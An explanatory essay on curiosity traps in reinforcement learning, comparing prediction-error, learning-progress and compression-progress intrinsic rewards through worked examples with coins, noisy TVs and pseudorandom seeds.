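# Learning progress, information gain and ensemble disagreement as fixes for curiosity traps

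## What is a curiosity trap, and what would count as escaping it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to favour actions that have led to high total reward. Reward for the task itself, such as points in a video game or a reward for reaching the exit of a maze, is called extrinsic reward. In many tasks it is so rare that the agent can't learn from trial and error. An agent that wanders a maze at random may never reach the exit, and until it does, every attempt earns the same reward, so the agent can't tell which actions were better.

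Designers therefore often add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own observations and models and not from success at the task. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the sum in its usual form:

r = r_extrinsic + β · r_intrinsic

Here β sets how heavily the intrinsic part weighs. The formula leaves open what the intrinsic part should measure.

One long-standing answer is prediction-error curiosity. The agent keeps a model that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action, and the intrinsic reward equals the prediction error. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) define this error as surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what then happened. The reward is zero when the model was certain and right, and it rises the less likely the model thought the outcome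 was. In practice, they use the squared distance between prediction and observation, which serves the same purpose. The reasoning is that the model errs most in places the agent hardly knows, so the reward draws the agent there until practice reduces the error and the agent moves on. This often works. In at least 70% of 48 Atari games, curious agents trained without access to the score outscored an agent acting at random.

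But practice reduces the error only where there is something to learn. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out this problem with an idea he had proposed shortly before. He wrote that in a partly random environment, the controller will focus on whatever is inherently unpredictable and keep collecting reward even though its model cannot improve. A curiosity trap, or stochastic trap, is a source of randomness that keeps producing intrinsic reward when the agent can learn nothing more from it.

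Researchers have since tried five main ways to fix the reward: rewarding agents for reducing their error, for finding shorter descriptions of their experience, for changes in their beliefs, for errors in copying a fixed random network, and for disagreement among several models. None has fully solved the problem, and Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration around such noise as an open problem.

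### The noisy TV

The standard example of a curiosity trap is a television showing white noise. No model can predict the next frame, so an agent rewarded for prediction error can stand in front of the screen indefinitely. Hou and colleagues call the noise from a TV that is simply on "state noise", and the noise from a TV that the agent can switch on with a remote control "action-triggered noise". The agent has to find the TV and stay near it to keep receiving state noise, whereas a remote control lets it produce the noise itself and may be available anywhere.

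The remote control can trap an agent even when the pictures are not noise. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes a TV with a limited number of channels, each with its own show, and a button that jumps to a random one. Even an agent that has memorized every show cannot predict which will come up next, so every press surprises it. With ten equally likely channels, the surprise is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, per press, and it does not fall with practice.

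An agent's prediction can fail because of epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty, and the agent can't tell which from the size of the error. More data would reduce epistemic uncertainty, as when the agent has not yet seen the shows. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, as when the button picks at random, and no amount of data removes it.

It can fail for other reasons too. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four sources of prediction error:

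- Too little data. The model has met few examples like the present one. This is epistemic uncertainty, and it is the only source that makes prediction error useful as a guide to exploration.
- Randomness. The thing to be forecast is itself partly a matter of chance, as with TV static or a coin flip.
- A model too limited for the job, either because it lacks information it would need or because no setting of its parameters fits the pattern.
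- Failed optimisation. A good forecaster exists within the model's reach, but the training procedure does not find it.

In OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, a plain-language companion piece, two of the same researchers attribute the trap to both randomness and limited models. The large-scale study also lists poor learning algorithms as a cause. So a trap does not require real noise. Savinov and Lillicrap describe an agent in a simulated maze that was equipped with a laser-like gadget. Rewarded for prediction error, the agent neglected the valuable object it was supposed to find and spent its time using the gadget to tag the walls. The appearance of each tag was predictable in principle, but the agent's model could not capture the physics, so the tags kept surprising it.

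This makes the line between the two kinds of uncertainty less clean than the definitions suggest. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) split a model's error on a given transition into a floor, which is the error that would remain at the end of training, and the excess above it. For an ideal model, the floor is exactly the aleatoric part. For a real network of limited size, it also includes whatever that network will never learn. A designer who wants to stop rewarding irreducible error has to decide whether that means error no model could remove or error this particular model can't remove. Bhaskara and Wang prefer the second definition, arguing that it directs a limited network to what it can learn.

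### Two agents that fell in

Burda and colleagues saw no trap in the video game runs of their large-scale study, so they built the one from the thought experiment in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could step forward, turn 15 degrees either way or do nothing. It earned +1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents with only this extrinsic reward never found the goal. With prediction-error curiosity added, they typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers put a TV in the maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically. In long enough runs, the agents still sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

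During that partial recovery, the agents also received the extrinsic +1, and nothing in the set-up made the channel changes more predictable over time. A run that ended at the goal therefore shows that the agent found the task reward and came to prefer it, not that the TV stopped generating intrinsic reward.

The other case is more instructive because nobody planned it. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms. Its rewards are so sparse that it became a standard test of exploration. The game is almost entirely deterministic, and the team at OpenAI expected curiosity to drive the agent to discover rooms and handle objects. But they also followed the recommended practice of using sticky actions, which meant that with probability 0.25 the controller repeated the agent's previous action instead of its new choice. This was meant to stop agents from succeeding by memorising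 a sequence of button presses.

Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent for errors in its forecasts of the next screen (strictly, of features that a fixed random network extracted from the next screen). Once training had settled, the agent went back and forth between two rooms, where the sticky controller gave it a source of unpredictable screens. Near the boundary, one more step might take the agent across or leave it where it was, depending on whether the controller repeated the old action, and the agent couldn't know which would happen. An event with probability 0.25 carries on average only 0.56 nats of surprise, less than a fair coin flip, but this one changes the whole screen. As Bhaskara and Wang note, a model trained to minimise squared error does best by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes, and the average of two different rooms is far from either. The agent finished with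 a mean score of 400, against 2,497 for an agent with no intrinsic reward. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in two other games, Private Eye and Pitfall!.

The maze shows that a curiosity trap can be built, and Montezuma's Revenge shows that a designer can build one by accident, through a precaution taken for different reasons.

### A coin, a switch and a TV

In a small numerical example, an agent is in a room with three objects and uses one of them at each step.

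- A coin of unknown bias, which the agent can flip.
- A switch with three positions. In each position a lamp is either always on or always off. That allows 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules, and at the start the agent considers all eight equally likely.
- A TV with a tiny screen of 100 pixels. Each time the agent looks, every pixel comes up black or white at random, independently of the others and of everything before. The agent knows this.

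The agent's uncertainty about the switch is purely epistemic, and its uncertainty about the TV is purely aleatoric. Its uncertainty about the coin is a mix of both, because more flips will reveal the coin's bias but won't let the agent predict the next flip with certainty.

Now suppose that the intrinsic reward is surprise, −ln p, and that the agent forecasts as well as its evidence allows. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the surprise of a fair yes-or-no question, one bit, is ln 2 or about 0.69 nats. When the agent first tries a switch position, "on" and "off" are equally likely, so the reward is 0.69 nats whatever the lamp does. The three positions give 2.08 nats in total, which is ln 8, the information needed to identify which of eight rules holds. After that the lamp gives no reward, so for the switch, prediction-error curiosity works as its designers hoped.

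The coin is another matter. If it lands heads with probability q, then an agent that knows q perfectly still expects a surprise on every flip of

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

This quantity is the entropy of the flip. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, it is 0.33 nats. For a fair coin it is ln 2, so the agent receives a reward of about 0.69 nats per flip indefinitely. Burda and colleagues note that with a perfect model, the expected reward equals the entropy of the transition, so the agent will seek the transitions with the highest entropy. Almost none of the reward comes from learning. Suppose the coin is fair and the agent starts out thinking every bias equally likely. Over 1,000 flips, its expected total reward is about 696 nats, of which fewer than 3 come from its initial ignorance of the bias.

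The TV gives a reward of 69.3 nats per look, 100 times as much as the fair coin, although there is nothing to learn from its pictures. An agent would maximise this reward by looking at the TV at every step and never touching the switch. Adding a task does not necessarily help. If success at the task gives a reward of 1 and β is 0.01, each look at the TV adds 0.69 to the total, so two looks add more than success does. A smaller β reduces the TV's contribution to the total, but it reduces the switch's contribution in the same proportion.

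### Three standards of escape

The claim that a different intrinsic reward solves the noisy-TV problem could mean at least three things, and a method can satisfy one while failing another.

The weakest definition of escape is that the reward for pure noise goes to zero as the agent's experience grows without bound. A reward for surprise fails even this test, as the coin example shows. The agent correctly measures its surprise at the TV as 69.3 nats, but maximising surprise is not what the designer wanted, so this is a specification failure. A reward equal to the excess over the floor that Bhaskara and Wang describe would pass, because once the agent knows the floor, the reward for looking at the TV is 69.3 − 69.3 = 0.

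However, the agent has to estimate the floor, and until the estimate is good the reward is wrong. Suppose the agent estimates the floor for the TV at 68 nats when the truth is 69.3, an error of under 2%. Each look then earns a reward of 1.3 nats, nearly double what the agent gets for trying a new position of the switch, so it stays at the TV until the estimate improves. This is an estimation failure, meaning that the reward is the right quantity but the agent measures it inaccurately. Estimation failures may not last, but agents have limited time, so a more demanding standard is escape in time, which requires the reward for noise to vanish soon enough to matter.

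Hou and colleagues apply this standard when they object that some existing methods escape noisy TVs eventually but need too much experience to do so. They tested this on a stream of handwritten digits. In the predictable part of the stream, an image of a 0 led to the identical image. In the random part, an image of a 1 led to a randomly drawn image of some digit from 2 to 9. An earlier method, which estimates the noise and subtracts it, took roughly 400 steps to bring its reward to zero in both parts. Until then it rewarded the two parts unequally, which would have led an agent to favour the random part for a while. Their own method, which rewards learning progress, needed about 150 steps. The two methods tie if only the eventual result counts. How much the extra 250 steps matter depends on how many steps are available, and a test on a toy stream of digits doesn't show how much they would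 matter in a maze or for a robot.

Neither standard is enough, because an intrinsic reward that is always zero meets both. It never rewards noise, but it also gives the agent no reason to try the switch. Ruling it out requires a third standard, escape at the optimum, which addresses what the agent should be doing instead of watching TV. Under this standard, the behaviour that earns the most reward has to be what the designer wanted.

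This is harder to check, because designers rarely write down what they want from exploration, and the usual substitutes can mislead. A common one is state coverage, the number of distinct states an agent visits. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports a noisy-TV test in a grid with 371 states, a number inflated by the TV's changing pictures. An agent with a random-network bonus covered 91% of the states, and a goal-directed agent covered 36%. But the agent with higher coverage also spent two to four times as long in the room with the TV, and many of the states it covered came from the changing pictures.

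In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) offer a precise substitute for the missing target. They ignore how hard a reward is to learn from and consider only what the policies that maximise it find out. They define one policy as exploring at least as well as another if someone could use its record of actions and observations to imitate, to any desired accuracy, the record the other would have produced, whichever possible world is the real one. The first policy's record then contains all the information the other policy could have revealed.

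Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which tells it whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display permanently off, or it can play with the display, which produces random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. Either way it can keep listening for the alarm. Inspection is strictly better exploration, because an agent that inspects gives up only digits and colours it could generate itself by rolling dice, while an agent that plays can never rule out that the alarm is about to ring, however long the silence lasts. Under a reward for surprise, every optimal policy skips inspection, whatever weight the agent gives to future reward. Better forecasting would not change that choice, because the agent already forecasts the display as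 well as possible.

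## Does rewarding learning progress stop an agent from chasing noise?

With a learning-progress reward, an agent is rewarded for the fall in its model's prediction error from one stage of training to the next. Once the agent predicts a random display as well as possible, its error stops falling and it gets no more reward from the display, even though the noise may keep the error high forever. Whether this works in practice depends on how well the agent can measure a fall that is often tiny, and on what other behaviour would make the measured error fall.

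### The coin under learning progress

Suppose the agent flips a fair coin, counts heads as 1 and tails as 0, and forecasts each flip with the share of heads it has seen so far. Even a perfect forecaster, who would answer 0.5 every time, has a squared error of 0.25 on every flip. The agent's share differs from 0.5 by chance, which adds 0.25/n on average after n flips. Its expected squared error is therefore

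E(n) = 0.25 · (1 + 1/n)

and the expected progress from one more flip is

E(n) − E(n + 1) = 0.25 / (n(n + 1)).

Neighbouring terms cancel when these amounts are added up, so the agent can expect at most 0.25 in total from the first flip onwards, even if it flips the coin forever. The reward for surprise gave it 0.69 nats on every flip. The subtraction also removes the unavoidable error of 0.25, so the agent never has to estimate it.

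Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, use the same cancellation in a general form. They consider a reward equal to the fall in the model's loss (its error, by whatever measure the designer picks) on a fixed set of test cases. Ignoring discounting, the rewards over a whole run add up to the starting loss minus the final loss, so the agent gets the most reward by building the best model it can. This is close to ideal if the designer wants an accurate model. But an exploring agent doesn't have the test cases, because it doesn't know in advance what the environment contains, and checking the model against a large test set at every step would take too much computation. The agent therefore has to judge its progress from the observations it happens to make.

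Learning progress is hard to detect when outcomes are noisy. Suppose an agent predicts each flip of a fair coin from the share of heads it has seen so far. After 100 flips, the expected progress from one more is about 0.000025. By then, the agent's share of heads is typically about 0.05 away from 0.5. If the share is 0.55, the squared error is about 0.20 when the coin lands heads and 0.30 when it lands tails. Errors on individual flips therefore vary by about 0.05 around their average, 2,000 times the progress the agent is trying to detect. Averaging out that variation would take on the order of four million flips.

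Testing the old and new models on the same fresh flip helps, because most of the luck then affects both. Their errors still differ by about 0.005 in either direction, which is 200 times the true progress. The flip has to be fresh because training on a flip moves the forecast towards its outcome, so the error on that flip always falls. This false progress averages about 0.5/n on the nth flip. Between the 100th and the 10,000th flip it adds up to about 2.3, although the true total for the coin is at most 0.25. Much of the later work on learning progress is about avoiding this estimation failure.

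### Three ways to measure progress

Schmidhuber described the trap in 1991 and proposed learning progress as the way out in the same paper. His agent has a forecasting model and a "confidence" module that learns how large the model's error tends to be in each situation. The reward is the change in the confidence module's estimate after it trains on the latest observation. He tested the agent in a world of 100 states that reacted to it partly at random. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

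He also sketched a variant in which a slow-learning network predicts how the model's output will change, and the reward is the absolute value of that prediction. This averages the changes before taking the absolute value, and the order matters. Around the 100th flip of the coin, each flip moves the forecast up or down by about 0.005. These moves average zero, so the reward is zero. An agent that took absolute values first and averaged afterwards would receive about 0.005 per flip while learning almost nothing.

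Schmidhuber's (2010) *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* illustrates the intended behaviour with red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains a generator of white noise. An agent rewarded for learning progress needs only to learn to open the next unopened red box.

This requires the agent to measure progress separately for red and blue boxes. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) explains that if a robot instead compares its recent error with its slightly earlier error, regardless of what it was doing, it earns reward for switching from an activity with high error to one with low error. Turning from the noisy TV to a lamp it already understands would look like a burst of learning. Turning back would lose as much reward,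 but a robot that looks only one step ahead doesn't take that into account. The paper also criticises the 1991 measure because chance may strongly affect a learner's state just before and just after a single experience.

Their own system divides the robot's possible situations and actions into regions, and splits a region in two once it has collected enough examples there. Each region has its own forecaster and list of past errors, and the system measures progress as the fall in the smoothed average of those errors. In a simulation, a two-wheeled robot tried to predict its distance from a toy that reacted to sounds. Sounds in one range made the toy move at random. Sounds in a second range made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero. Sounds in a third range made it stop, so the distance depended on how the robot drove.

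The robot soon concentrated on the jumping toy, then moved to the stationary one, and rarely made the sounds that produced random movement. Across 100 runs, it learned the difficult but learnable part about 2.6 times faster than a robot acting at random. But it was behind the random robot for roughly the first 3,000 actions because it spent them on the easy part.

Lopes, Lang and colleagues connected the idea to standard theory in *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress* (2012). They measure progress as the drop in a model's cross-validated loss when the last k experiences are added to its training data. Cross-validation tests each forecast on an observation the model didn't train on, which avoids the false progress described above. They prove that in a finite world with fixed rules, the expected progress shrinks in proportion to 1/n²,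 as it does for the coin.

Because the agent sees only a noisy estimate of this progress, they add a safety margin, α√ν, to keep it from abandoning a situation when the estimate is low by chance. As the formula stands, however, ν is the variance of the individual losses, not of their average, so it does not shrink with experience. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, √ν settles at about 0.66 nats. With a fixed α, the margin would bring back a permanent bonus for noise, unless the designer sets the threshold for "known" above the margin.

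In experiments in a 25-state world with some very noisy states, agents using learning progress still found the best route. When the rules of one state changed after 900 steps, these agents explored it again, while agents that judged their knowledge by counting visits did not adapt.

All of these tests used small worlds or hand-picked measurements. *GRIMGEP*, a later framework for choosing goals, starts from the observation that methods based on absolute learning progress often fall short when the agent receives only raw images.

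### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues designed Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, to work on raw images. It has two neural networks. The dynamics model f forecasts the next observation from the current observation o and the action a. The error model g forecasts how large the dynamics model's error will be, much like Schmidhuber's confidence module. A run repeats these steps:

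1. The agent takes an action, compares the dynamics model's forecast with what it then observes, and computes ε, the logarithm of the mean squared error.
2. It stores the transition in a memory for training f, and stores o, a and ε in a short queue of recent errors for training g.
3. It computes the intrinsic reward, r = g(o, a) − ε. Until the queue is full, the reward is zero.
4. It trains its policy on the extrinsic reward plus β times r.
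5. Every N steps, it updates both networks. The errors in the queue date from before the update, so the new g predicts how well the previous version of f would have done.

The reward is positive when the current model's error is lower than its predecessor's expected error in the same situation. In front of a noisy TV, g learns to predict a large error and the actual error is about as large, so the difference averages out near zero. Like Oudeyer and colleagues' regions, the error model allows progress to be measured across similar situations, but here a network learns which situations are similar. The agent computes ε before f trains on the observation, which avoids the false progress that comes from testing on training data.

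The second model, g, does not make individual rewards less noisy. Suppose the coin has landed heads in 55 of 100 flips. On the next flip, the log error is −1.60 for heads and −1.20 for tails, while a well-trained g predicts the average, −1.40, so the agent receives +0.2 or −0.2 at random. If the agent had kept the previous version of f and run both versions on the same flip, the difference would have been about 0.02 whichever way the coin landed. The first term of LPM's reward averages over outcomes, but the second still depends on the individual flip, so LPM relies on the policy's training to average over many rewards.

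It also relies on g being accurate. If g overestimates the log error of a noisy screen by 0.1, the agent earns an average reward of 0.1 each time it looks at the screen, until further training corrects the mistake. Hou and colleagues report strong results on noisy mazes and games, which suggests such mistakes did not dominate there.

### A lower bound on the reward

Hou and colleagues support the design with a theorem that connects the reward to information gain, which is how far the data move the agent's beliefs about the model's parameters. They write IG for the gain and prove that

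r ≥ IG / c.

If the noise is Gaussian and independent across observations, c = n/2 for n observations, so the reward is at least 2/n times the gain. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the reward is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They acknowledge that the analysis is difficult without the Gaussian assumption.

The theorem and the algorithm define the reward r slightly differently. In the theorem, the first term is the log error averaged over every parameter setting the agent considered possible beforehand, and the second is the log error of the setting that best fits the data. The algorithm uses a single network instead of a distribution over settings, and it computes r from one transition at a time.

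Even for the r in the theorem, a lower bound gives only half of what a designer needs. It guarantees that an agent that learns a lot receives at least some reward. To rule out a large reward for learning almost nothing, one would need an upper bound. The proof leaves out two quantities, neither of which can be negative, and putting them back gives an exact equation:

c · r = IG + (divergence of the old beliefs from the new) + (best fit − average fit under the new beliefs)

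Information gain measures the divergence of the new beliefs from the old. The second term measures the divergence of the old beliefs from the new, and it can be very large when the first is tiny. Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses, A and B, and makes 2,000 observations, so that c = 1,000. In both cases below, A is correct and the data almost rule out B.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
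| Initial belief in A | 99% | 50% |
| B's mean squared error, relative to A's | 2.72 times | 1.01 times |
| Information gain | 0.01 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Reward guaranteed by the theorem | 0.00001 | 0.0007 |
| Actual reward | 0.01 | 0.005 |

In case 1, the agent is already nearly certain and learns almost nothing, yet it receives twice the reward of case 2, where it settles an open question. Both cases satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Hou and colleagues call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but here the reward falls as the gain rises, so it isn't monotone in the ordinary sense. For noise, this means the theorem guarantees zero reward when the gain is exactly zero but doesn't limit the reward when the gain is slightly above zero.

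A second theorem is meant to show that the average in the first term is necessary, because with a single earlier parameter setting in its place, the reward could be negative even when the agent had gained information. The proof picks an earlier setting that fits the data better than the current one. But the paper recommends using the best-fitting setting as the current one, so no earlier setting can fit better. There is still a weaker reason to average. If the single earlier setting happened to be the best one already, the reward would be zero despite a gain in information, and averaging prevents that. A real network only comes near the best fit, so its reward could also be negative without averaging.

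Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the proportion by which error falls, so a fall from 0.01 to 0.001 earns 2.3, as much as a fall from 1 to 0.1. The coin's expected error can only halve, from 0.5 after one flip to 0.25, which lowers its logarithm by just 0.69. The error on a perfectly predictable transition can keep falling toward zero, so an agent could keep earning reward by refining forecasts that were already good enough for any purpose. That would be a specification failure. The possibility follows from the formula, but the test on handwritten digits showed no sign of it, since the reward for the predictable images soon fell to about zero.

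### Forgetting and relearning

An agent rewarded for learning might earn more by forgetting what it knows and learning it again. Whether this works depends on how the measure of progress treats losses. Suppose an agent's success rate at a task drops from 90% to 50% and then recovers. If drops count as negative progress, the total reward is −0.4 + 0.4 = 0, or slightly less with discounting, because the loss comes first. If the measure uses the absolute value of each change, the total is 0.8.

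Some designers deliberately use the absolute value of learning progress. *CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) trained a simulated robot arm on four kinds of task: reaching, pushing a cube, picking one up and placing it, and stacking. The agent regularly tests itself and chooses what to practise in proportion to the absolute change in its success rate, so a drop in success leads to as much practice as an equal rise.

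In one run, after about 80,000 episodes, the agent began to fail at picking and placing, which it had already mastered, because training on other tasks had overwritten part of the network. The absolute value of its measured progress on that task rose, and it went back to practising it. A second experiment shifted the perceived position of one cube partway through training. Agents that followed absolute progress regained 95% of their earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for agents that chose tasks at random.

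Researchers have observed forgetting followed by relearning, and here it was useful. But nothing in *CURIOUS* rewards the agent for getting worse, because progress only decides which task it practises, while its policy trains to succeed at that task. An agent whose policy maximised absolute progress would have an incentive to get worse. Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, warn that absolute values need care because a designer is unlikely to want to reward predictions for becoming worse.

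Counting losses as negative doesn't fully stop an agent from earning reward by relearning what it forgot, either. The cancellation that Kim and colleagues describe holds on a fixed set of test cases, whereas a practical agent measures progress only on what it is observing now. If the agent's network is too small to model two rooms at once, its model of room A deteriorates while it is in room B, but it receives no negative reward for that. If it stays away long enough, both the current model and the older one used for comparison will have forgotten room A. When the agent returns, the current model recovers first, and the agent earns reward for the difference. It could keep earning reward this way by alternating between the rooms indefinitely, without ending up with a better model.

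LPM has some protection, because if g still predicts the old, small error, the agent's first observations on returning to room A earn a negative reward. But g is also a network, trained on a short queue, and may have forgotten room A too. Oudeyer and colleagues gave each region its own forecaster partly because single networks that learn many things tend to forget. The back-and-forth between rooms is inferred from how agents measure progress, and none of these experiments demonstrated it.

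### Learners that never settle

An agent might also try to learn more slowly so that it collects reward for longer. This doesn't increase its total reward if the reward is signed progress on fixed test cases, because the total depends only on the first and last loss, and discounting makes later progress worth less. In most designs the agent couldn't slow its learning directly anyway, because the designer chooses the learning rule and the policy only chooses actions.

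However, the learning rule can make an agent chase noise if the reward measures how much a model changes rather than how much it improves. Linke and colleagues compared 14 intrinsic rewards in a test where each action lets the agent sample one quantity. Some quantities were constant, some drifted, and some were pure noise around a fixed average. A learner with a fixed step size corrects its estimate by the same fraction of the error every time, so it never stops reacting to noise. With a step size of 0.1, its forecast for a fair coin moves by about 0.05 on every flip. An agent rewarded for the size of that change would keep receiving reward even though its forecast is no longer improving.

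They favour changing the learner. An "introspective" learner reduces its step size when its errors keep changing sign, which is typical of noise, and keeps it high when its errors keep the same sign, which suggests there is something to learn. In a sample run, the step size fell for the noisy quantities and stayed high for the drifting one. Across their tests, simple rewards for the amount of learning produced good behaviour as long as each learner was introspective. A reward's apparent resistance to noise therefore comes partly from the learner that computes it.

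Linke and colleagues found that rewards that require improvement led to worse behaviour when the quantities being learned drifted. An agent that tracks a drifting quantity well keeps its error constant, so it makes no progress and earns no reward, even though its error would grow if it stopped tracking. A designer who wants the agent to maintain its knowledge as well as extend it has to reward something other than improvement.

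### Skills that start late

Many skills show no progress at first. Suppose a task leaves the agent's error at 0.25 for 500 attempts, then the agent grasps the principle and the error drops to zero. Measured progress during those 500 attempts is zero, less than the 0.000025 the agent can expect from a coin it has already flipped 100 times, so an agent that follows current progress would choose the coin. An agent that planned ahead and knew about the drop would expect a reward of 0.25, but with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 500 steps away counts for only 0.7% of its size.

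Kim and colleagues trace part of the problem to the choice of the older model. If it is only a few updates old, the agent may give up on difficult transitions too early, and if it is very old, the agent is too optimistic about how much it will still learn. Storing many old versions of a large network takes too much memory, so they keep one running average of past parameters instead. After each update, the average moves 0.05% of the way towards the current model, so it mostly reflects the last 2,000 or so updates. Averaging also smooths out some of the measurement noise. This method helps when progress is slow, but if the model has not begun to improve, no choice of window will show progress.

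Acting at random some of the time helps an agent find what it can learn. In Oudeyer and colleagues' simulation, the robot at first grouped a randomly moving toy and a stationary toy in a single region, where its error was rising. It collected enough examples to split the region only because it sometimes acted at random. Its error for the stationary toy then began to fall, and the robot turned to that toy. Colas and colleagues' agent made little progress on picking and placing or on stacking for the first 35,000 episodes, but because a fixed share of its choices were random, it kept trying both tasks until it could learn them. The researchers concede that their agent can still be slow to notice when a task becomes learnable.

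The same random choices also send the agent back to the noise. Colas and colleagues added up to seven impossible tasks, in which the arm had to push cubes that moved randomly out of its reach. The more of these tasks there were, the greater the advantage of following progress over choosing at random. But with four learnable tasks and seven impossible ones, 64% of the random choices go to impossible tasks. The agent can't drop these tasks, because its progress is zero both on tasks it will never learn and on tasks it has not yet begun to learn.

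## What would an agent do to get the most compression progress?

A learning-progress reward measures only how much an agent's error falls from one stage to the next. Compression progress also rewards the agent for understanding its past experience better. For example, an agent that grasps a principle after 500 failed attempts has learned something about all 500 of them. The agent keeps a record of everything it has observed and done, and a program, the compressor, that encodes the record in as few bits as it can. Whenever a better compressor shortens the encoding, the agent's reward is the number of bits saved.

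Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, writes this as

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h) − C(p(t+1), h)

where h is the agent's whole history up to time t+1, p(t) is the old compressor and p(t+1) the new one. C is the number of bits the encoding takes, including the compressor's own length. Both compressors have to encode the same history. A forecasting model can do the job, because it can give short codes to outcomes it considers likely and long codes to the rest.

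Under this rule, the agent earns reward by discovering new patterns. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and the agent at first treats it as fair. It stores 1,000 flips in 1,000 bits. When it notices the bias, it needs only about 469 bits for the flips and 5 for the bias, so it earns about 526. The next 1,000 flips take 469 bits both when they arrive and afterwards, so the reward stops. White noise earns nothing, because a frame from the 100-pixel TV takes 100 bits under both the old compressor and the new one. A dark room earns nothing either, because its description is already about as short as it can be.

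Including the compressor's own length also prevents the false progress that comes from testing a model on its training data. A compressor that memorised the TV's frames would save 100 bits per frame on the data but grow by the same amount. This protection fails if the designer treats the compressor's size as fixed however much it memorises, which is tempting with neural networks. Re-encoding the whole history is also slow. Schmidhuber suggests running the compressor as a separate process that issues a reward whenever it finishes, so a reward may arrive long after the action that led to it.

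### Science, art and jokes

Schmidhuber thinks this drive explains much of what people do out of curiosity. Newton's law of gravity is a short piece of code that shortens the record of every falling apple, and general relativity saves further bits by accounting for deviations from Newton's predictions. Artists and comedians combine familiar things in ways that reveal a regularity nobody had noticed, so the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the separate parts did. A song is rewarding when the listener is just able to pick up its pattern. The listener gains little from a song they have heard ten times in a row or one in a completely unfamiliar tonality.

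He separates beauty from interest on the same basis. A face close to the observer's mental prototype is beautiful because it takes few extra bits to store, but it is interesting only while the observer is still learning to describe it in fewer bits.

The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal, as Schmidhuber acknowledges, such as the grin he saw in the mirror while learning to juggle. He proposes experiments in which people would rate their enjoyment as their predictions improve. The New Atlantis (2009), covering his talk on the theory at that year's Singularity Summit, objected that people who admire a Jackson Pollock painting admire the painting, not whatever short equations might lie behind it.

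Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, gives a different reason to doubt that people can get the most compression progress. Much evidence suggests that they value a reward r that is t units of time away at roughly r/(1 + t), which makes them change their minds as it gets closer. Suppose a painting offers either 100 bits of insight at once or 150 bits after a two-minute wait, and t is in minutes. Ten minutes beforehand, the two options are worth 100/11 = 9.1 and 150/13 = 11.5, so the viewer plans to wait. In front of the painting, they are worth 100 and 50, so the viewer takes the 100 bits. Looks concludes that people can't voluntarily follow the sequence of glances that would yield the most compression progress, and that they prefer art that paces them.

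A designer of curious agents may not mind if the theory is slightly wrong about people. But even if science, art and jokes all produce compression progress, an agent that maximises it will pursue them only if nothing else produces more.

### The seed and the key

The rewards over an agent's lifetime add up in a simple way. Each reward compares two encodings of the same history. The history then grows, and each new observation adds some bits under whatever compressor the agent has at that moment. Without discounting, and apart from a constant for the initial compressor, this gives

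total reward = bits the observations took when they arrived − bits the whole history takes at the end

For white noise the two terms are equally large, and for a dark room both are close to zero. The total is highest for data that look random when they arrive and later turn out to have a very short description. When Kim and colleagues measured progress on a fixed set of test cases, the agent's total reward could never exceed its initial loss. This total has no such limit, because new observations keep adding to the first term.

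Steve Rayhawk described a way to produce such data, in a thought experiment that Looks reports. It uses a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that expands a random string, called the seed, into a longer string that no practical test can distinguish from coin flips. With a seed of n = 1,000,000 bits, it goes like this:

1. The agent receives 2,000,000 pseudorandom bits. It finds no pattern and stores them as they are.
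2. It reads the seed, which is 1,000,000 random bits. The old compressor can't shorten these either, so the record now takes 3,000,000 bits.
3. The agent finds a new compressor that keeps only the seed and the generator's code, which might take 10,000 bits, and recomputes the rest. The record shrinks to 1,010,000 bits.
4. The agent earns 1,990,000 bits. If it repeats the exercise with a new seed, it already has the code and earns the full 2,000,000.

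*Looks* counts only the pseudorandom string, which shrinks by about n. Schmidhuber's rule gives about 2n, because the old compressor also has to encode the seed. Either way, the reward grows with n and has no upper limit.

For comparison, suppose the agent has recorded 1,000 falling apples, with 20 positions per fall and 10 bits per position. That is 200,000 bits, so even a perfect law of gravity couldn't save more than a tenth of what one seed does, and the agent can discover the law for those apples only once. The seed has also left the agent's record 1,010,000 bits longer than before the exercise, and 1,000,000 of those bits are coin flips.

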